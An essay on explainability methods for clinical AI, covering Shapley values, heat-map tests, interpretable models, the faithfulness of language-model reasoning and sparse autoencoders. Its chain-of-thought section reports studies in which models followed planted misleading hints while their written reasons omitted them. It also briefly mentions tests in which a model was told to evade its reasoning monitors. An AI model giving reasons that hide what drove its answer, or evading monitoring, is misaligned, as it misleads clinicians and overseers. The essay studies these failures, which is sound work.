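Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of patients who are over 75 and have low oxygen, and adds nothing for either alone. If half of all patients are over 75, half have low oxygen, and the two are unrelated, the average output is 0.25. For a patient with both, the Shapley method divides the remaining 0.75 equally, assigning 0.375 each to age and oxygen.

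A second model adds 0.75 for age and, independently, 0.75 for low oxygen. For the same patients, it gives the same two Shapley values as the first. If treatment restores the patient's oxygen, the log-odds fall by 1.0 in the first model and by 0.75 in the second, although oxygen's Shapley value is 0.375 in both. Bordt and von Luxburg showed in general that Shapley values include interaction effects in the values for single variables, and found that a random forest they examined relied on interactions of very high degree.

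Clinicians will want to know how changing an input would affect a prediction. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who asks this about a patient's blood pressure. A Shapley value doesn't answer the question, because it compares the patient with the average. The doctor would do better to enter the new blood pressure and run the model again.

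Correlated variables also make it unclear how to calculate v(S) when some variables are unknown. There are two main methods. The conditional method (some papers call it observational) averages over patients who resemble this one on the known variables. The interventional method fills in the unknown variables from any patients, ignoring the correlation.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a small example that shows how the interventional and conditional methods differ, adapted here to a hospital ward. A model outputs 1 if the patient has low oxygen and 0 otherwise. Half of all patients have low oxygen, so the average output is 0.5. The record also lists whether the patient is receiving oxygen, which agrees with the first variable in 90% of cases. For a patient who has low oxygen and is receiving oxygen, the output is 0.5 above average, and each method divides that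 difference between the two variables. The interventional method gives all of it to low oxygen. The conditional method gives 0.3 to low oxygen and 0.2 to the treatment, even though the model doesn't use the treatment variable.

A developer who wants to know whether a model relies on race, or on a "portable" label, should prefer the interventional method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an out-of-distribution problem with this method. Because it ignores correlations, it can combine one patient's age of 85 with another patient's pregnancy, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model behaves for patients who can't exist. The conditional method avoids such patients but requires modeling how all the variables relate to one another.

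Specialists disagree about when to use interventional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends them for almost all purposes and another that recommends the opposite for risk management. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that the original SHAP paper defined its values conditionally but in practice approximated them with the interventional calculation. A clinician therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" alone whether a chart is meant to show interventional or conditional values.

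Correlation between input variables also makes their importance rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models, all built by the same tree-based method on a standard breast cancer dataset of cell measurements. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cells have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped between models 48% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. For three other closely correlated pairs, the rate was between 28% and 42%. Each ranking was faithful to the model it came from, but a researcher who trains one model and concludes that perimeter matters more than area is mostly reporting an effect of the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training. Similarly, when a hospital updates its model, the reasons shown for a prediction could change even though the medical facts have not.

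*Beyond Additivity* (2025) reports that ordinary Shapley values assigned biologically implausible importance to variables in a prostate cancer dataset. A corrected method that allows for correlated and irrelevant variables agreed better with established evidence.

Günther and colleagues would keep SHAP, but they want the supplier to attach a card to each explanation. The card would report how stable the explanation is, whether it is related to the model's behaviour near this patient, and what the user may and may not conclude from it. One of their two worked examples is a medical diagnosis. The proposal makes the supplier responsible for checking the model for interactions, which a doctor has no means of doing. They acknowledge that if the model contains strong interactions, the card can't connect the SHAP values to the prediction and can only warn the user.

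### How heat maps are computed

For an image, the input variables are pixels. In the oldest kind of heat map, each pixel's colour shows how much the network's score for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this rate of change, called the gradient, for every pixel.

Gradients can miss strong evidence. If a network is already certain that a lung contains fluid, making one pixel of the fluid brighter changes nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image, fading in the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way. For pixel i:

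contribution = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of the gradient at pixel i along the path from b to x

Here x is the real image and b is the blank one. Because of the first bracket, a pixel with the same value in both images gets no credit, however the network uses it. If the blank image is black, the blackest parts of an X-ray get no credit, which can include air that has leaked around a collapsed lung, since it shows up as black.

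Grad-CAM, which is popular in medical imaging, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer's activity forms a stack of coarse grids, perhaps 7 squares by 7, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on it, adds the grids together, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image. The resulting smooth blob looks like a region a radiologist might circle, but part of its smoothness comes from the stretching.

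A fourth method, Guided Backpropagation, follows the gradient backwards through the network and throws away the negative values at each step. It produces crisp, detailed pictures.

### Testing the heat maps

For some years, researchers judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require deciding what a correct map looks like. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until all the learned weights were gone. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change beyond recognition.

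Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but barely changed those from Guided Backpropagation on any of the networks or image sets tested. Integrated Gradients fell in between. In one example, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. By one measure, the old and new maps stopped agreeing almost immediately because positive and negative contributions had swapped places, but a person looking at the maps would not have noticed.

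In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels until each network had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks can't have learned any real relation between image and label, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it did not explain anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

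The maps also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A map that outlines the heart on a chest X-ray will look right to a cardiologist, even though an edge detector can draw the same outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images used. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object and its map looked different for a random network. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but the test is still useful. It can reveal that a map looks right even when the network has learned nothing, though passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

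Two medical studies then tested the networks and the maps on real X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined several models that other groups had proposed for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, the models relied on shortcuts and had not learned the real signs of disease. This could easily happen early in a pandemic if the positive and negative images came from different hospitals.

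The study's recommendations include better training data and external validation, or testing a finished model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Testing at a new hospital can show that a model fails but not which cue caused the failure, so a developer who wants to fix the model still has to examine what it responds to.

In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and their colleagues tested whether heat maps highlight the correct areas of medical images. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes how they ran seven widely used methods on chest X-rays with 10 common conditions, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and compared the highlighted areas with human experts' judgement. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven did consistently worse than radiologists,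 and the team concluded that the maps weren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

That conclusion seems right, but the comparison measures plausibility and provides little evidence about faithfulness. Suppose a network detects an enlarged heart from a mark left by the scanner. A faithful map would highlight the mark, and would score worse against the radiologists than a map that simply outlined the heart. When a map misses the diseased area, a clinician looking at one X-ray can't tell whether the map or the network is at fault.

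More recent work has produced maps that look better and some that are more reliable. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) shows Grad-CAM and a successor, Grad-CAM++, applied to chest X-rays with an enlarged heart and with partial lung collapse. Grad-CAM++ draws tighter boundaries, which Eshkiki and colleagues count as an improvement in interpretability, though they add that both methods need clinical validation to rule out spurious correlations. The need for validation deserves more weight than the tighter boundaries, because a map can tightly outline the wrong region.

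*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Rudin's approach to images with a network designed to show how much each image patch contributes to the prediction. Its maps changed greatly when the network's weights were randomized, so it passes Adebayo and colleagues' first test. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that heat maps had a clearer link with clinicians' opinions than with their decisions.

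### Counterfactual images

A heat map shows which region of an image influenced the prediction, but not which feature in that region mattered. This is the interpretability gap that Hildt describes. A counterfactual explanation instead gives an example close to the original for which the model gives a different answer. For a risk score, the explanation might be that the patient would have fallen below the alert threshold with an oxygen level of 94% instead of 88%.

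With images, the smallest change that flips a network's answer is often a faint scatter of pixels that no one can interpret. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a second network that has learned to produce realistic X-rays. The second network alters a real image as little as possible until the diagnostic model changes its answer from healthy to diseased. If the altered image has new cloudy patches in the lungs, that is reassuring. If the lungs are the same and the only change is to a letter that a technician placed in the corner of the film, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

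The finding is only probable because the second network may have changed other things besides the letter. X-rays with a different corner letter might also come from a brighter machine, so a realistic edit to either the letter or the brightness tends to change both. The auditor should therefore take fresh X-rays, change only the letter, and see whether the diagnoses flip. This direct experiment on the model can confirm the finding by changing the cue, as the first task requires, which heat maps cannot do on their own.

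A single pair of images also proves fairly little. Günther and colleagues discuss a similar problem with counterfactuals for tabular data. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant to save $10,000 more. She will naturally assume that saving even more would also work, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. All three assumptions can be false for a complicated model. A doctor who reads a counterfactual about one patient makes the same assumptions. An auditor can avoid the problem by producing hundreds of pairs and looking for changes that recur, which is one reason counterfactual images suit a developer's audit better than use on the ward.

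### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

For tabular data, the answer is mostly no. Caruana and colleagues compared their models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task: predicting 30-day readmission from nearly 4,000 input variables. They trained the readmission models on about 196,000 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on about 101,000 from the following year.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | 30-day readmission (AUC) |
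|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are a strong black-box model for this kind of data, and the additive model with pairs matched or slightly beat them. The table doesn't include a neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That margin would put them at around 0.86, level with the best additive model.

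The team that made this comparison had also developed the additive method, and developers tend to tune their own method most carefully. But Bordt and von Luxburg also describe additive models with few interactions as often competitive on tabular data, and Karthikeyan K's dialysis results support this, at least with regard to neural networks. Eshkiki and colleagues state that interpretable methods may predict less well than complex ones, which is true of plain logistic regression in the table above but not of the additive models.

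Perhaps the better objection is that the readmission model is hard to read. It has 4,456 terms, and nobody is going to check that many curves for another dangerous term like the one for asthma. Caruana and colleagues respond by sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a given patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last hospital stay, including chemotherapy and steroids. Together they raised the log-odds by 1.54, which multiplies the odds by more than four. A doctor can understand that list quickly. Sorting is better for explaining a prediction than for finding dangerous terms, though, because a term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed for years.

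There is much less evidence on interpretable models for images. An additive model needs variables that mean something individually, and a single pixel doesn't, since the same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in the next. Designers have to build interpretable image models from larger units, such as patches, similar past cases, or named clinical concepts (as in concept bottleneck models). *Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications* (Guo, 2026) reports a model that reads the brain-wave recordings of intensive care patients by comparing them with earlier cases, and that performs as well as experts. This is encouraging, and brain-wave recordings are at least closer to images than to tables, but the best black box might be better than the experts. It is too early to say how much accuracy, if any, an image model loses by being interpretable.

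Text falls between the two. To predict risk from a clinical note, a developer can first convert the note into readable variables, and the loss in performance depends on how much information the conversion discards. In Karthikeyan K's intensive care work, that loss was about two points of AUC at most. Those results cover models that output a single number. When a doctor asks a language model for advice, the output is several paragraphs, and there is no additive model that writes paragraphs to compare it with.

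## Written reasoning from language models as an explanation

A doctor can ask a language model for its reasons, and the model will write several paragraphs in reply. This written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the explanation clinicians most often see from these models. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, an evaluation in fertility medicine, states the hope that written reasoning will let clinicians scrutinise a model's steps, understand them and eventually trust its recommendations.

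Many recent models write out their reasoning at length, in a text called the trace, before writing the response that the user reads. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace, so a doctor can normally check only the response.

### Sound, persuasive or faithful

A specialist can judge whether reasoning is medically sound by reading it. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 90.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 86.4%. DeepSeek R1's longer reasoning did not make it more accurate, and its errors included circular logic and omitted alternative diagnoses. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors were clinically reasonable answers, which a reader is less likely to catch.

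Persuasiveness depends on how readers react. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 for ChatGPT-5, 3.65 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 3.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The laypeople gave all three similarly favourable ratings. The panels were very small, but the laypeople evidently weren't responding to the differences in accuracy that the physicians saw.

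To judge whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer and the reasons change together. Reading the reasons is not enough, because an invented reason can be both sound and persuasive.

### One case, three tests

Afolabi and colleagues present an exam question about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections. He has light skin and silver hair, and microscopy shows large sacs full of microbes in his white blood cells. The correct answer, option A, is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that affects immunity and pigment. Option B is leukocyte adhesion deficiency, another inherited immune disorder, which would explain the infections but not the hair.

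In the first test, the researcher adds a sentence: "Hint: the correct answer is B." Suppose the model chose A without the hint.

| Answer with the hint | Reasons given | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hair and white cells | The model resisted the hint |
| B | The hint, among others | The hint misled the model, but a reader can see that |
| B | Infections only | The reasons omit what changed the answer |

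In the second test, the researcher changes one fact about the patient, here the boy's hair from silver to brown, and asks the model again. If the answers change, hair colour affected them, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the model had cited the silver hair but its answers stay the same, that stated reason is suspect.

The third test changes the written reasoning but not the case. The researcher deletes one of the model's steps or inserts a mistake, then has the model continue from there to an answer. If the answer never changes, it probably didn't depend on the steps.

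### Results with misleading hints

Afolabi and colleagues ran the hint test on 100 questions. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a version of the test on 8,627 questions and checked what the models disclosed on 1,153 of them. The hints in both studies included a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct.

| Study | Model | Chose the asserted wrong answer | Visible reasons omitted the assertion |
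|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 100% |
| | Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 49% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 100% |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad | R1-14B | 73% | 73% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 93% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 49% | 87% |

ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it chose the wrong answer equally often whether it mentioned the hint or not. Afolabi and colleagues detected mentions by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also concede that models trained to follow instructions might be expected to comply with an explicit hint. The omission still matters because a doctor who reads only the reasons can't tell that the model followed a hint.

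Linzmayer and Elhadad also tried fabricated evidence, a false clinical claim that supports the wrong option. This worked less well than the bare assertion, misleading GPT-5.4 on 21% of questions, and the responses mentioned it more often. Two models, R1-14B (a small version of DeepSeek R1) and gpt-oss-120b (a larger open model from OpenAI), had visible traces. These traces mentioned the false cue much more often than the responses did, leaving it out in only 2 to 19% of cases.

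The effect of an assertion depended heavily on its source. An assertion from an authority moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, an unattributed one by 53, and one from the patient by only 4. In a hospital, a senior colleague's mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter is therefore presumably more worrying than a patient's own theory.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that fabricated evidence made models give in more often when it was part of the first question, but less often when it arrived after they had answered. It also found that the rate of giving in varied more between medical questions than between models, so a single rate for a model is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

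*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader test, found more mixed results on disclosure. It tested seven models with seven kinds of hint across 1,804 questions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in up to 84% of cases, and GPT-4o in 20 to 30%. The printed formula divides by all questions, but a figure as high as 84% only makes sense as a share of the answers that switched. When the hint was a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer, acknowledgement averaged below 10%.

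### Results from deleting and changing facts

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model quote the part of the case that each reasoning step relied on. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly small or older models, using 150 questions. They removed each clinical concept that a model had cited, and the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts.

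Exam cases contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who used all of them might keep the same answer after losing one. In the boy's case, the first deletion removed the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. The results therefore don't show that 77 to 90% of the stated reasons are false.

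Deletions appear to have harmed more answers than they improved, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude the reverse and take it as a sign that the reasons were rationalisations. ChatGPT-5 began with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Deletions spoiled 5% of the right answers on average, or about 4.6 per 100 questions, and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or about 2.5. The second percentage is larger only because there were so few wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

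Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers depended less on the cited concepts than wrong answers did (21% versus 40%), and suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts. Another explanation is that models are less certain when they are wrong, so almost any edit can change their answers. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, changed its answer about half the time when the question was only reworded. Some concepts may have seemed to matter because of random variation.

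Changing a fact avoids some of these problems because the case remains complete. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a second language model to write the altered cases, and ask about each case several times. They define the effect of a fact as:

effect = average, over the fact's alternative values, of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers keep the same proportions and grows as those proportions shift. Matton and colleagues also measure how often the explanations imply that each fact mattered. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two measures across all the facts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the facts that most affect the answers.

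In one study's clearest example, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time when the candidates swapped genders. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. A patient's race could likewise affect clinical advice without appearing in the explanation. On medical questions, the study found explanations that misrepresented which evidence had influenced GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these models are now old.

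A doctor might instead ask the model which change would have altered its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this on tabular data and found that the changes models proposed usually altered the answer but were far larger than necessary. A model might give 110 as the blood pressure at which it would have predicted low risk, when 135 would have been enough.

### Results from editing the reasoning

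The best evidence that written reasoning affects answers comes from *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two open models that answer questions about medical images, on 1,000 questions each. After a model had written its reasoning, a second model changed one clinical detail in it, such as changing a mass from present to absent. The researchers then checked whether the answer changed to match.

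When the researchers inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, the answer changed to match it in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Written reasoning therefore affects these models' answers, though a sizeable minority of answers did not follow the text even when it was presented as the model's own. Both models were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right, a distinction that is critical in surgery.

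These results are compatible with the hint tests because reasoning can determine the answer and still leave out what shaped the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad showed this with 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the false cue. They cut each trace at several points, attached the opening part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish 30 times. The model kept giving the wrong answer, which only the earlier reasoning could have caused.

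With fabricated evidence, the wrong answer reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the typical trace, compared with 72% for a bare assertion. The later figure may only mean that models tend to settle on an answer near the end, since the researchers did not compare these traces with ordinary ones.

### Whether the results apply to current models

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. Linzmayer and Elhadad could see only its responses, but they found it harder to mislead than the two open models. In another sign of improvement, the three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested were almost unaffected by examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. Earlier research had found that such examples could sway models.

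However, less susceptible models have not disclosed more. GPT-5.4's responses omitted the bare assertion nearly as often as gpt-oss-120b's did. It seems reasonable to expect similar omissions from newer models, at least in the responses that doctors read, until someone shows otherwise.

Reasoning traces may not stay as open as they were in the two older models. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less suitable for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

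Access to the trace can make it easier to detect answers swayed by something other than the clinical evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a small language model to flag such answers, giving it either the trace or the response. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 78% of them when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% when it read any model's responses. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the small model's instructions after studying the same data.

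All of these tests also used questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas doctors use these models with free text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning and proposes extending the deletion tests to diagnoses written in free text.

### Citations that a clinician can check

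Some systems cite guidelines or entries in the patient's record. A clinician can check these citations whether or not the model relied on them, so none of the tests above applies.

One defence of language models is that written reasons a doctor can check may be enough. Suppose a model recommends halving a drug dose and cites yesterday's blood test and a guideline that requires the reduction below a certain level of kidney function. A pharmacist can check both in a minute. If the guideline applies and the test result is correct, the recommendation is right, even if the model actually made it because a note in the record suggested it. Doctors routinely give one another reasons like these, and their colleagues judge them by the evidence rather than by whether they match what went through the doctor's mind.

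The defence works for the drug dose because two facts and a rule settle the question. It works much less well for the six-month-old boy. A model that followed the hint to leukocyte adhesion deficiency could cite his infections from the record, along with a textbook that lists such infections as a sign of the disease. Both citations would be accurate, but the diagnosis would be wrong because the model would have left out the silver hair and the white cells. To notice the omission, the doctor would have to review the whole case, which is most of the work of diagnosing it.

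Doctors who form their own view first are better protected, because they already know which findings the answer must explain. Trainees interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German general practice, typically did this, then used the model to challenge their assumptions. Doctors who work this way would do well to leave their own diagnosis out of the prompt, because models readily adopt an answer the user asserts.

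The source can also be wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff may copy a diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. A citation to the latest note would look correct, and only someone who checked the original test result would find the mistake.

Citations are least useful for detecting faults that show up only across many patients. If a guideline allows two treatments, a model could recommend the better one less often to patients of one race and still cite the guideline correctly every time. A doctor who checked any one recommendation against the guideline would find nothing wrong. An auditor would have to compare the recommendations for large numbers of similar patients, or examine the model's internal activity to find out what influenced them.

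## Features inside the model and what they show in medical cases

Many of the numbers in a neural network's internal activity are the outputs of neurons, small units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that a neuron in a language model typically responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. They attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron. An auditor therefore can't label most neurons with a single concept, such as fever or pregnancy.

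### Concepts spread over several neurons

A toy network with only two neurons can represent three symptoms:

| Symptom (at strength 1) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | +1 | 0 |
| Cough | −0.5 | +0.87 |
| Rash | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A cough of strength 2 sets neuron 1 to −1 and neuron 2 to +1.74. An auditor who watched only neuron 1 couldn't tell the cough from a rash, which also sets it to −1. The two neurons together identify the cough, because no other single symptom produces that combination. Researchers therefore look for directions, or fixed combinations of neurons that rise and fall together, and treat these as the features.

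The arrangement works only if few concepts are present at once. If a patient had all three symptoms at equal strength, both neurons would be at zero, the same as for a patient with none.

It isn't obvious that medical networks combine concepts by simple addition like this. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. The researchers pasted two X-rays into opposite corners of a blank canvas and compared the network's activity for the combined image with a weighted mix of its activity for each X-ray alone. Across 100,000 pairs, the best mix used about half of each and matched closely (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), although the weights varied a lot from pair to pair. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because two X-rays on one canvas are not the same as two diseases in one chest.

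### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate concepts from the mixture. Researchers choose one layer of a finished model, record its activity on many inputs, and train the autoencoder on those recordings without changing the model. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did this with MAIRA-2, a language model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They chose a layer in the middle of the model that produces 4,096 numbers for each token (a word, part of a word or piece of an image), and trained the autoencoder on 34.7 million such sets of numbers.

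The autoencoder converts each set of numbers, x, into a longer list, z, with one entry for every feature in its dictionary. In the standard version:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

W_enc is a grid of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training sets all three. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either active to some degree or off. Bouzid and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which about 256 were active for an average token. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activity from the active features:

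x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec holds one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The penalty keeps the list of active features short. Suppose the toy network's neurons have values of 1 and 1.74. Fever and cough at strength 2 each would produce those values. So would fever and cough at strength 3 with a rash at strength 1, because equal amounts of the three symptoms cancel out. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for the first combination and 0.7 for the second, so training favours the one with fewer symptoms. That is usually sensible, but it would be wrong for a patient who had all three.

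The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If only fever is present, at strength 2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder's value for it is 1.95. Top-k versions avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k most active features, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error. A batch version fixes only the average number of active features, so a complicated scan can use more features than a simple one. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold that each feature must exceed to count as active.

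At this point the features are still only numbered. To label one, a person compares inputs that activate it strongly with inputs that don't, and works out what sets the first group apart. Doing this by hand for 16,384 features is impractical, so Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 examples per feature and had it write a description. They then tested whether GPT-4o could use the description to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature.

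Each autoencoder covers a single layer. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of training one autoencoder at $1,000 to $4,000, and the cost of a project that compares several dictionary sizes at more than $10,000. A developer can easily afford that, but a hospital might not be able to.

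### The preeclampsia example

The best-known medical example comes from a March 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model at the time.

An autoencoder on one layer shows which features are active there, but not how they lead to an answer. To trace those steps, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons at every layer with a related network, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They could then calculate how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed later features and the answer. They mapped these effects for one prompt at a time in an attribution graph, removing connections that contributed little and grouping similar features by hand. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

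The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia.

The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, yet it activated features that normally respond to the word, the condition's symptoms or discussion of the condition. In the graph, features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and liver abnormalities fed into the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less. The preeclampsia features then fed into features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder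 and bile duct disorders, which could instead explain the pain and liver results, were active at the same time.

Because the graph describes the stand-in model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for other symptoms of preeclampsia also switched off. The model's most likely question became whether the patient had a decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

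That change supports a causal claim, which a list of active features alone could not. It also allows a rare check on the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, and this stated reason matches something that did affect its answer.

It is less certain how much the model normally depends on these features. In the paper's introductory example, inhibiting a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. If the medical experiment used similar settings, it shows that the preeclampsia features can control the model's question, but not that the question would have changed if they had only been switched off.

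Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms and a clear-cut diagnosis. They warn against using such tools to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

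Another case was less clear-cut. A 45-year-old man had a month of fatigue and worsening breathlessness, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the features for swollen ankles and breathlessness, as a cardiologist would hope. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also contributed to the suggestion, but his listed symptoms fed into them only weakly.

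Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to tell the two conditions apart. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its answer. The model's written rationale was that chest pain would change both the diagnostic approach and the urgency. A doctor would probably find that convincing, but the graph neither confirms nor refutes it.

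In a third case, a woman developed a sudden severe headache at the gym. Features for bleeding around the brain led to a sensible question about neck stiffness. Features for meningitis symptoms were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely, so an active disease feature is not a diagnosis. Metzger and colleagues, who write as clinicians, similarly describe sparse autoencoders as auditing tools. They argue that features for lung fluid and an enlarged heart may put a model's diagnosis of acute heart failure in context but can't establish that it is correct.

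### Features in medical images

Most of the medical studies of sparse autoencoders discussed below concern scans. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images from 1,844 scans and set aside the scans from three of the ten institutions for testing. They trained autoencoders on two pretrained networks: BiomedParse, built for medical images, and DINOv3, for images in general.

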